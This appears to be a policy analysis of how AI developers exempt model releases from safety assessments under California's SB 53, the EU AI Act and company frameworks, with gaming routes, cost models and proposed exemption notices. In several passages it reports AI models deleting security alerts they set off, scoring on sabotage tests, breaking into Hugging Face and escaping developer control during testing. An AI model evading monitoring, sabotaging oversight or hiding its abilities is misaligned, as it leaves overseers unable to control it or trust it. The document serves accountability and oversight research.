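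SB 53 counts both the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model toward its total. This rule matters because developers now put much more of their computation into reinforcement learning than they used to. The example is easier in the EU, where the initial training alone is seven times the limit.

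The result is less clear if one company releases the weights after the initial training and an unrelated company adds the reinforcement learning. The finished model still took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the limit, and neither company has done so by itself. On a literal reading, this could be a frontier model without a frontier developer, and nobody would have to publish a report on it.

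Distillation causes a bigger problem. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and generating text takes about two. Consider a large model with a trillion active parameters that trained on 50 trillion tokens, and a small model with 20 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens, of which the large model wrote one trillion:

| Stage | Operations |
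|---|---|
| Training the large model | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Generating the large model's trillion tokens | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the small model | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

The large model is three times over California's limit. The small model's own training comes to about 1% of the limit, or about 3% counting the generated text. It exceeds the limit only if the large model's training counts too.

SB 53 doesn't mention distillation. If the developer started the small model from scratch, it didn't modify the large one, so the natural reading is that the 3 × 10²⁶ operations don't count. But some developers make a small model by cutting parts out of a large one and training what remains. This looks like a "material modification" of the large model, and if it is, all the large model's training would count. Two small models with nearly the same abilities could then have opposite legal status because of how the developer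 made them.

The EU's text is a little broader. An explanatory passage in the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the total, along with initial training and fine-tuning. That brings the small model to 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, still less than a third of the EU's limit. The passage doesn't mention the original training of the model that generated the data. The Commission could designate the small model anyway, but it would first have to know about it.

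New York's legislators tried to close this gap. The version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 expressly covered a model made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the act may not keep the June wording when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As in California, the developer decides first and the state's Attorney General can sue.

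The distilled model and the two-company model show the weakness of a limit based on computation. But a developer can calculate the amount of computation before it trains the model, and an investigator with access to the company's records can check that calculation in a way that isn't possible with OpenAI's "plausible chance".

### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet these legal requirements. It covers frontier models as California defines them and models with systemic risk as the EU defines them. OpenAI still uses its older Preparedness Framework, which it says "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". A release can therefore fall under either framework without falling under the other.

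| Release | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A small distilled model, well below both legal limits, that might reach High for cyberattacks | Not covered, unless the Commission designates it | Covered |
| A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that is far behind the frontier and has no plausible chance of reaching High | Covered | Probably not covered |
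| A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Covered under EU law only, unless the Commission accepts an exemption | Depends on its capabilities |
| A model above both limits whose main danger is political manipulation | Covered | Not covered on that ground |
| An agent that only OpenAI's staff use | Covered in some cases, for the risk that it gets around human oversight | Covered if it substantially advances the frontier |

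The new framework covers a broader range of harms. Under it, a risk is severe if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. It also covers manipulation and loss of control, although OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and expects to handle much of that risk by monitoring models after release.

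Every model covered by the Frontier Governance Framework goes through automated screening tests before deployment. Under Section 4, OpenAI records the results of its risk assessment in a Model Report, which also serves as the transparency report California requires, and publishes details in a system card or elsewhere when the model launches. This commitment is firmer than the Preparedness Framework's, which covers only "major deployments".

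For models under the EU's rules, OpenAI will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". This could happen because of further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a new use that materially increases the risk, or a serious incident. OpenAI will also decide every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. It will not consider an update necessary if the capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

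Separately, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model. This wording allows OpenAI to test updates, the most common kind of release, but doesn't commit the company to doing so.

The framework also has no explicit test for when a model is "substantially modified", which triggers a new report in California. The rules on updating EU reports come closest, but OpenAI limits them to models under the EU Act. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it decides this, and rules written for a different law probably don't meet that requirement. OpenAI could fix this by adding a paragraph. Until it does, anyone disputing the lack of a report on an update has no stated standard to cite.

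### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 arose from an argument about whether one of OpenAI's own rules applied. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026), the company treated the model as having High capability for cyberattacks, its first launch at that level. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but couldn't rule it out.

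Days later, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework and therefore SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had tested the model fully and published the results. But the group argued that once a model was rated High for cyberattacks, the framework also required special safeguards to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place.

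OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the system card, which stated this condition, was meant to clarify it. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, according to OpenAI's indirect tests and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, but the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

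Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. It also pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The system card has evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise the model found a key in a log and used it to delete the security alerts it had set off. In Apollo Research's sabotage tests, it scored an average of 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. But the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of long, multi-stage attacks, and Apollo found it rarely acted deceptively.

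Improvement in autonomy doesn't prove that the model had reached whatever level OpenAI had in mind. The weaker part of OpenAI's position is that it handled uncertainty inconsistently. It treated the model as High for cyberattacks and added safeguards because it couldn't rule that level out, yet when it had no reliable way to measure autonomy, it treated the ability as absent and left safeguards out.

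The ambiguity in OpenAI's framework might also help the company less in court than it did in the press. SB 53 excuses statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so OpenAI would have a fair defence if the state accused it of misleading the public. But the law makes no such exception for a developer that fails to comply with its framework. A judge would still have to decide what the framework required, and might well accept OpenAI's reading.

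The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there seems to have been no public finding on the complaint. The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. He and Calvin also thought the models seemed to have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But Johnston conceded the wording was open to dispute, because the threshold refers to unknown vulnerabilities "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that the ones in this attack qualified.

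By then, OpenAI had designated a new framework, in place of the Preparedness Framework, as the document that California's SB 53 requires. The new framework doesn't include the special safeguards at the centre of the February dispute or an explicit promise to halt development. If OpenAI broke its promise on either today, the state would probably find it harder to argue that the company had failed to comply with its legal framework. It could still argue that OpenAI had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. Both documents, however, contain the uncertain phrase about "all severity levels".

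### Enforcement so far

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, so the state could use a breach of SB 53 to support its case.

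The choice of laws affects the size of the penalty. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), compared with up to $1 million under SB 53. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and a court to order changes in how the company works. Those changes might matter more to OpenAI than either sum.

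SB 53 was not designed for an incident like this one. Its public reports are due when a developer deploys a model, but the attack involved experimental models during testing. Its duty to report a loss of control applies only if someone dies or is injured. A separate category of reportable incident covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments had narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

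OpenAI denies that it has been careless. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had published detailed reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the Attorney General. No court has ruled on the allegations.

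The Attorney General had subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn, and says the company provided only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to the complaint it refused to give details of all the incidents. If that account is accurate, even an investigator with legal powers may struggle to find out what happened inside a company. A wrongly exempted model would be even harder to investigate, because there might be no incident to ask about.

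The same month, four nonprofit groups brought a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) likewise concerns AI agents that acted without human control. Private groups can't sue for SB 53's penalties, and these plaintiffs are instead asking for court orders under the unfair competition law.

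## How can a scope rule be gamed, and how could an outsider tell?

A developer games a scope rule when it shapes a release, its label or the rule itself to avoid an assessment that the rule's purpose would require. Developers have many opportunities to do this because they usually apply the rules to their own releases. Outsiders would struggle to show that a developer did it deliberately, because most of the methods look like ordinary business decisions.

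### What counts as gaming

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the legal term "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of a law, defeats its intent and makes economic sense. Lying about a model's training computation wouldn't qualify, because it is illegal. The definition doesn't require proof of a motive, only that the conduct makes economic sense. Gaming is narrower, because it includes only conduct meant to avoid the assessment.

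An honest mistake is not gaming. If staff exempt an update they believe is small and it turns out to be much better at hacking, the exemption was wrong, but nobody set out to avoid a test. Proportionate testing isn't gaming either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously while thresholds set sharp boundaries, so some models will always fall just outside a rule while being almost as risky as those just inside it. A developer that runs a few days of screening tests on such a model, instead of a months-long study, may be doing what the rule's drafters wanted.

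A useful test is whether the developer would have made the same decision without the scope rule. A company is gaming the rule if it divides a finished update to keep each part below a trigger, but not if it releases the parts separately because they were ready at different times. Usually only people inside the company know why it split the update, so outsiders have to look for indirect evidence.

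### Seven routes to an exemption

In the table, "documented" means a developer has done the thing described, regardless of motive. "Consistent with the record" means known events fit the pattern but have other good explanations. "Hypothetical" means there is no known case.

| Route | Trace it would leave | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the label | Marketing that contradicts the label, or a label that changes while the model stays the same | Documented |
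| Splitting one advance into several releases | Several releases in a row that each fall just short of a trigger | Hypothetical |
| Choosing the comparator | A reference model that changes from one safety document to the next | Consistent with the record |
| Opening access in stages | Public users before the date of the assessment or report | Documented |
| Counting compute narrowly | Performance that seems too good for the reported computation | Hypothetical |
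| Releasing a variant in place of the flagship | A variant that scores close to, or above, the model whose assessment covers it | Consistent with the record |
| Rewriting the trigger | Two versions of a policy with different wording | Documented |

A label is the easiest of these to use, because a developer can choose it after finishing the model. OpenAI called GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model", Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", and each gave its label as the reason for a missing report. OpenAI's marketing didn't really contradict its label, since a model can beat its predecessor and still trail the best models. But Google contradicted its own label by promoting the supposedly limited trial to all its free users.

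A developer could avoid a full assessment by splitting an advance across two releases. For example, if a 4-point gain in hacking ability on some index triggers a full assessment, a developer with a 6-point improvement could release the model in March with a limit on how long it works on each answer, then raise the limit in May, keeping each gain below 4 points. Comparing each release with the last fully assessed model, as in the earlier example using Epoch AI's index, would prevent this.

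An outsider could look for an unusual number of releases just below the trigger. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found this pattern among French companies, which face costly labour rules once they have 50 employees. Far more companies were just below that size than would otherwise be expected. But that study used data on a whole economy. An AI developer releases perhaps a dozen models a year, and few safety frameworks have a numerical trigger, so this method would rarely give a clear answer.

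A developer can also make a release look less significant by choosing what to compare it with. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4.1 with o3 on general "intelligence", which left out coding, is consistent with this, but it was also an obvious comparison. Developers can also compare their models with those of competitors. Zhu notes that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike version 2.0, lets deployment decisions take into account a model's marginal risk relative to competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could weaken standards across the industry. If a developer names the model it used for comparison, outsiders can rerun public benchmarks on both models, as long as the older one is still available.

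In the best-known case of early access, Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to 2026 testimony by Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that she said the model itself was not a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes the deployment as a test and adds that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, failed to tell his board about it.

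Microsoft made that deployment, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI staged access to escape a review. Staged access is often a precaution, as when OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners. It becomes gaming if the developer keeps postponing the tests while the number of users grows. Outsiders can usually find the dates of public access and of safety reports, but often can't find the number of users at each stage.

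A developer could count compute narrowly by leaving part of the training out of the total. It could also shift work from training to when the model answers, which no existing compute threshold counts, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes how a developer close to a compute limit could buy more human-written text. This is expensive but takes no computation to produce, whereas generating text by machine is cheaper but takes a lot. Outsiders can estimate a model's training computation, but only the developer has the records needed to confirm the estimate.

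A developer could also hold back a flagship that needs a full assessment and sell a nearly equal variant by relying on an older assessment. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, just after it withheld its flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra. This fits the pattern, but OpenAI tested Sol's behaviour directly, so the likelier explanation is that Sol was fit for release and Astra was not.

Rewriting the trigger is the best-documented way to game a scope rule, because both versions of the text usually survive. Anthropic, for example, removed its fourfold compute trigger. Meta made a less visible change in March 2025, when it replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a different file under the same version number. Zhu found that Meta had cut the words "most advanced" and "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered a model that matched but did not exceed the frontier.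 This made the framework narrower than the definition Meta had accepted in Seoul.

A developer can have a good reason to narrow a rule. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped handling persuasion under its framework. A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, thought the company could reasonably deal with persuasion through its terms of service, because the risk is difficult to evaluate before deployment. But Oren Etzioni, former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. He wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue.

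Some outsiders now track these traces systematically. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Free Systems' *Model Cards* sets out 28 dated cards from nine developers so that readers can compare the safety evidence. But a collection of cards leaves out models that never had one, so anyone looking for exemptions also needs a complete list of releases.

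### When would gaming pay?

Suppose that a full assessment, including the delay to the launch, costs a developer C. Let p be the chance that someone successfully challenges the exemption, and L the developer's loss if that happens. A developer that cares only about money gains from the exemption when

C > p × L

In this invented example, the assessment costs $2 million and delays the launch by two weeks, which costs another $8 million in lost profit, so the total cost, C, is $10 million. A successful challenge costs $100 million in lost customers, legal fees and emergency testing.

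| Chance of a successful challenge | Expected loss | Net gain from the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 million | $9 million |
| 5% | $5 million | $5 million |
| 10% | $10 million | $0 |
| 25% | $25 million | −$15 million |

The developer breaks even when p equals C / L, which is 10% here. Most of the cost comes from the delay. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the EU AI Act costs up to €400,000 for some systems, which is small compared with two weeks of lost sales. If screening tests cost $100,000 and delayed the launch by only two days, the total cost would be about $1.2 million and the break-even chance would fall to 1.2%. A developer would have much less reason to game a rule that required only screening tests.

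A fine alone may not be enough to make a developer comply. If the developer in this example faced one maximum penalty of $1 million under California's SB 53 and no other loss, it would gain $9 million from the exemption even if it were certain to be caught. It would have a reason to comply only if it also feared that it would lose customers or that a court order would disrupt its business.

The chance of a successful challenge is also lower than the chance that someone complains. If outsiders notice half of all doubtful exemptions but can prove their case in only a tenth of those, p is 5%. Journalists questioned the missing report on GPT-4.1 within a day, but they had no test results to show that the label was wrong. The Midas Project could make a much more detailed complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had assessed that model and published a long system card. A developer can therefore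 face more legal risk for documenting a model than for declaring it exempt.

Recent lawsuits may increase what a developer could lose by mislabeling a release more than they increase its chance of being caught. Four nonprofits sued the leading developers in November, asking the court to freeze the development of the most advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court has ruled on their allegations. Even if the nonprofits win, it would not become much easier to discover that a particular release was mislabeled, because the case is about whether companies should build such models at all.

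The inequality leaves out what the developer learns from the assessment. If testing is worth V to the company, because it might catch a flaw that would otherwise cause an expensive disaster, the exemption benefits the company only when C − V is greater than p × L. With V at $6 million, the break-even chance in the example falls from 10% to 4%. The inequality also assumes that the company acts as a single decision-maker. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date is affected by a delay immediately, while a lawsuit may come years later and affect the whole company. Harm to the public counts only to the extent that the developer has to pay for it, which is the main reason to have an outside rule.

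### Silence and the "out of scope" label

People should normally be suspicious when a company says nothing about the quality of its product. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why in 1981. Suppose five developers each have a model with a different risk score, from 1 (safest) to 5. The public knows that each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost.

If all five developers stay silent, the public assumes an average risk of 3. The developers with scores of 1 and 2 can look safer by publishing. The average among the remaining three is then 4, so the developer with a score of 3 publishes too. The average of the last two is 4.5, so the developer with a score of 4 also publishes. Only the most dangerous model's score is then unpublished, and the public can work it out from the developer's silence.

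This reasoning depends on the public knowing that the developer has results to publish. An "out of scope" label gives the developer an accepted reason not to have any. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if investors can't tell whether a manager has any news, a manager with bad news can safely stay silent. A developer with bad test results can do the same if readers accept the label.

Suppose developers declare 100 releases out of scope. They didn't test 70 of them, got good results on 20, and got bad results on 10. A reader who sees only the label should think there is a 10% chance that the developer is withholding bad results. If the reader knew that the developer had tested the model, the chance would be 10 in 30, or one in three. The label therefore makes developers with bad results harder to identify. It also gives those with good results less reason to publish, because staying silent raises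 little suspicion. And some of the 70 untested models may be unsafe too.

Real audiences may be too trusting even without a label. In laboratory experiments for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin found that people were not suspicious enough of senders who withheld information, and that senders with bad news took advantage of this. But developers can have innocent reasons for silence, such as keeping useful details from attackers.

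Readers can recover some of the lost information by asking the developer directly whether it ran dangerous capability tests. The developer can truthfully say that it ran none, or that it ran them and the model was below every threshold. Refusing to say whether any results exist is more suspicious than not publishing a system card.

### What is known about intent

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath that Sam Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. An unsigned article, *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, cites the New Yorker as identifying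 the model as GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4. If that is right, the disagreement was about whether an update needed a safety review.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that the committee had approved only one.

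Murati gave first-hand evidence and risked prosecution if she lied. She now runs a competing AI company, but Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023, which makes hostility alone a less likely explanation for her testimony. Still, she was recalling a conversation from years earlier. Altman might have misunderstood his lawyers, and her belief that his statement was false doesn't establish why he made it.

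The trial did not settle the question. In the second week of May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) noted that no "smoking-gun" document had yet appeared, and quoted the judge as saying that the case came down to whom the jurors believed. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported that the jury then rejected Musk's claims. But Musk was suing over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict neither confirms nor refutes Murati's account of the safety review.

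These events also appear to date from 2022 and 2023, before OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. They are a reason to doubt unsupported assurances that a model doesn't need review, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI has gamed the scope rules it adopted later, let alone that Google or Anthropic has gamed theirs.

Zhu's study of silent revisions offers indirect evidence about several companies, which described weakenings of their safety frameworks less fully than strengthenings. Zhu considers two explanations from research on organisations. One is "structural secrecy", in which specialists each see their own part of the work and nobody sees how the problems add up. The sociologist Diane Vaughan partly attributed the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger to this, and something similar could happen when many people edit a safety framework. The other is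 that organisations show outsiders formal rules but do something different in practice. Zhu thinks this explains the gap better, though he doesn't infer intent. The gap comes mostly from vague descriptions, so it is weak evidence of concealment.

An outsider can tell from public documents that a developer used a label, changed a rule or released a model before its safety report, but not which labels the staff considered and rejected, or whether they had already seen worrying test results. Emails and draft memos might show this, but none about the decisions on GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro seem to have become public. No court or regulator seems to have found that an AI developer chose a category to avoid a dangerous capability assessment. Even inside a company there may be no independent record, since seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero for involving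 internal auditors.

### Other fields where firms choose their own category

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that avoision under the EU AI Act is still little documented, so they look to older laws. For instance, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition. A developer could do much the same by distilling a small model from a large one, if the law counts only the small model's own training.

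Japan's whaling programme is a closer parallel to an "experimental" release. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify. The judges asked whether the programme's design, including the number of whales, was reasonable for its stated scientific aims, and did not try to establish the officials' motives. Outsiders could likewise ask whether the developer of an experimental AI release needed so many users to get the feedback it wanted.

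Some firms have briefly changed a product to fit a more favourable category. From 2009, Ford imported Transit Connect vans to the United States with temporary rear seats, so that they counted as passenger vehicles and faced a 2.5% duty instead of 25%. Once the vans had cleared customs, contractors removed the seats. (Yew and colleagues attribute this to Chrysler, but the customs case was against Ford.) Ford lost in a federal appeals court in 2019 and agreed in 2024 to pay $365 million. An AI developer could similarly launch a model with strict limits, claim the lighter treatment, and lift the limits a few days later.

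American medical devices offer the best comparison for small updates. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014), in *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, counted 77 original approvals for pacemakers, defibrillators and similar implants between 1979 and 2012, and 5,829 supplements for changes to them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed these supplements, often without requiring new human trials. One supplement covered Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a thinner wire for connecting a defibrillator to the heart. Medtronic stopped selling it in 2007 because the wires were fracturing. This can happen without anyone gaming the rules, because the regulator itself accepted that an earlier device was a good enough guide to a new one.

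For many lower-risk devices, the manufacturer alone decides whether a change needs a new FDA clearance. It must seek clearance if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". Otherwise it keeps its reasons on file, where FDA inspectors can read them. The FDA advises manufacturers to compare a changed device with the version it last cleared, so that a series of small changes can't add up to a large one without review.

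Manufacturers still get this decision wrong. In 2010 Olympus began selling a redesigned duodenoscope, a flexible instrument that doctors pass through the mouth to treat the bile ducts, after deciding that it needed no new clearance. The FDA told the company in 2014 that it did. By then, hospitals had begun to link the instrument, which was very hard to clean, to outbreaks of drug-resistant infections. A review in 2010 might not have prevented the outbreaks, since duodenoscopes that the FDA had cleared also spread infections. But the FDA had the power to inspect Olympus's files, and it still did not overrule the company's decision for about four years.

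## What would make an exemption checkable?

Unlike medical device makers such as Olympus, AI developers rarely have to record why they exempted a release, and the public has no right to see any record that exists. Five changes would make these decisions easier to check, and each has a different weakness.

| Remedy | What it would catch | What it costs | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
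| Published exemption notice | Exemptions with no stated reasons or no tests behind them | A few hours' writing per release | Giving vague reasons, or not calling a change a release |
| Screening tests for every release | Unexpected gains in the areas tested | Days of testing per release | Using weak prompts, easy tests or a low limit on the model's effort |
| Fixed comparator (the last fully assessed model) | A series of small steps that add up to a large one | Keeping the old model and testing it again | Calling a light assessment a full one, which resets the comparison |
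| Assessment at set intervals | Unannounced changes, and models that only staff use | One large assessment every few months | Releasing a model just after the cut-off date |
| Outside decision or review | Mistaken or self-serving judgments | Staff time, access to secrets and some delay | Choosing the reviewer, narrowing the task or withholding evidence |

A notice would have been most useful for GPT-4.1. OpenAI's statements left unclear whether it had run dangerous capability tests, and a form with a space for the results would have made the question hard to avoid. But a developer can fill in a notice honestly and still be wrong that a release needs no assessment, because the notice discloses only the evidence the developer already has.

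Screening produces new evidence about the release itself, though the scores depend on how hard the testers try. On the web page that records its policy's history, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it probably hadn't underestimated its models by much. A developer that wanted low scores could leave out the same techniques on purpose.

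### A one-page notice

The notice below is for an invented model. A notice like this has to be short, because a developer with twenty releases a year won't write a long report on each.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Release | Model B 1.1, version of 3 March. Open to all paying users from 10 March. |
| Ground for exemption | Small update, under section 3 of our framework (version 4). |
| Reference model | Model B 1.0, version of 5 November. Full assessment finished on 20 November, below every threshold. We have kept a copy. |
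| Differences in training | 15% more reinforcement learning, mostly on code. No new biology data. |
| Differences in access | Twice the text limit and half the price. Same tools and safeguards. |
| Screening results (reference model, new model, warning level) | Hacking: 31%, 35%, 45%. Virology: 40%, 39%, 50%. AI research: 22%, 24%, 35%. Run on 4–6 March with refusals removed and at the highest effort on sale. |
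| Not tested | Long attacks on simulated networks. |
| Decision-maker | Head of safety testing, 7 March. One colleague disagreed, and her reasons are on file. No outside review. |
| What would reopen the decision | A score above a warning level, a new tool, fine-tuning access, release of the weights, or a serious case of misuse. Expires on 10 September in any case. |

The entries on training and access list what changed, without any argument that the changes are small. This follows Zhu's proposal for changes to safety frameworks. Readers would learn very little from "minor improvements", but if they see that most of the extra training was on code, they know to look at the hacking score.

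The developer also needs to leave old notices online. Zhu found that Anthropic had published an itemised list of changes across four versions of a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, but had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list against them.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for a hypothetical developer, is a partial precedent for the "not tested" entry. Under the template, the developer's model cards would name the risks it considered and explain why it included or excluded each one.

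The conditions for reopening an exemption have to be events that someone can observe. A condition such as "if capabilities increase significantly" would leave staff having to make the same judgment they made the first time. The expiry date covers anything these conditions miss.

### Screening twenty releases

Suppose a developer makes 20 releases a year and two of them need a full assessment, but nobody knows in advance which two. Its screening tests flag 90% of the releases that need a full assessment and wrongly flag 20% of the rest. On average, each year:

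full assessments = (2 × 0.9) + (18 × 0.2) = 1.8 + 3.6 = 5.4

releases missed = 2 × 0.1 = 0.2

The developer would do about a quarter of the work of assessing everything and would miss one release every five years. The table compares this with the alternatives, using the invented costs from the earlier gaming example ($2 million for a full assessment and $100,000 for screening, excluding the cost of delay). It assumes that a full assessment never fails.

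| Approach | Full assessments a year | Releases missed a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess all 20 | 20 | 0 | $40 million |
| Screen all 20 | 5.4 | 0.2 | $12.8 million |
| Trust labels, if staff recognise both releases | 2 | 0 | $4 million |
| Trust labels, if staff recognise only one | 1 | 1 | $2 million |

Labels would be the best choice if staff always recognised the right two releases. But an outsider can't tell which of the last two rows describes the company, and the company may not know either.

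Screening costs $10.8 million a year more than labels that catch half the releases they should, and it catches 0.8 more releases a year, or $13.5 million per extra release caught. Assessing everything costs another $27.2 million a year and catches another 0.2, or $136 million per extra release. A developer worried about misses would probably do better to lower its warning levels before it starts assessing everything. If that raised the catch rate to 99% and the false alarm rate to 50%, the developer would run about 11 full assessments a year and miss one release every fifty years.

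Screening also makes the notice more informative. Before the tests, a release has a 10% chance of needing a full assessment. Among the 14.6 releases that pass, the chance is 0.2 / 14.6, or about 1.4%.

These figures depend on the 90%, which is hard to establish. A developer could run its screen on older models that it already knows to be dangerous, but it won't have many. A screen that catches only 74% of such models would still catch ten out of ten about 5% of the time. The misses may also share a cause. If the tests don't cover some new type of input, the screen will miss every release that is dangerous for that reason, even if it catches 90% of dangerous releases in the long run.

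METR suggests a cautious warning level for biology. Under its template, a model is presumed to have reached the danger level if it scores about as well on biology benchmarks as models whose developers have already taken precautions. The developer can overturn this presumption with better evidence, such as a laboratory study with human participants. Until someone produces that evidence, a doubtful score counts against an exemption.

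### Anthropic's regular reports

Anthropic is the main example of a developer that assesses its models at set intervals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, requires each Risk Report to cover every publicly deployed model, however small the update. Anthropic can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

The second report contains two disclosures that a release-based rule would not have prompted. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published the report on 14 August 2026, and it covers the period to 15 July. The company disclosed Model 2, an internal model it had no plans to release, and said that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. But the filters were off for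 eleven months, including some weeks after the first Risk Report in February, so regular reporting didn't fix the problem quickly.

A report that covers every model doesn't examine each one in depth. Judging by its contents list, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has about a page on all models other than Model 2 and Mythos 5 in its part on misalignment. That may be enough if the others are clearly weaker, but it is much less than a full assessment of each.

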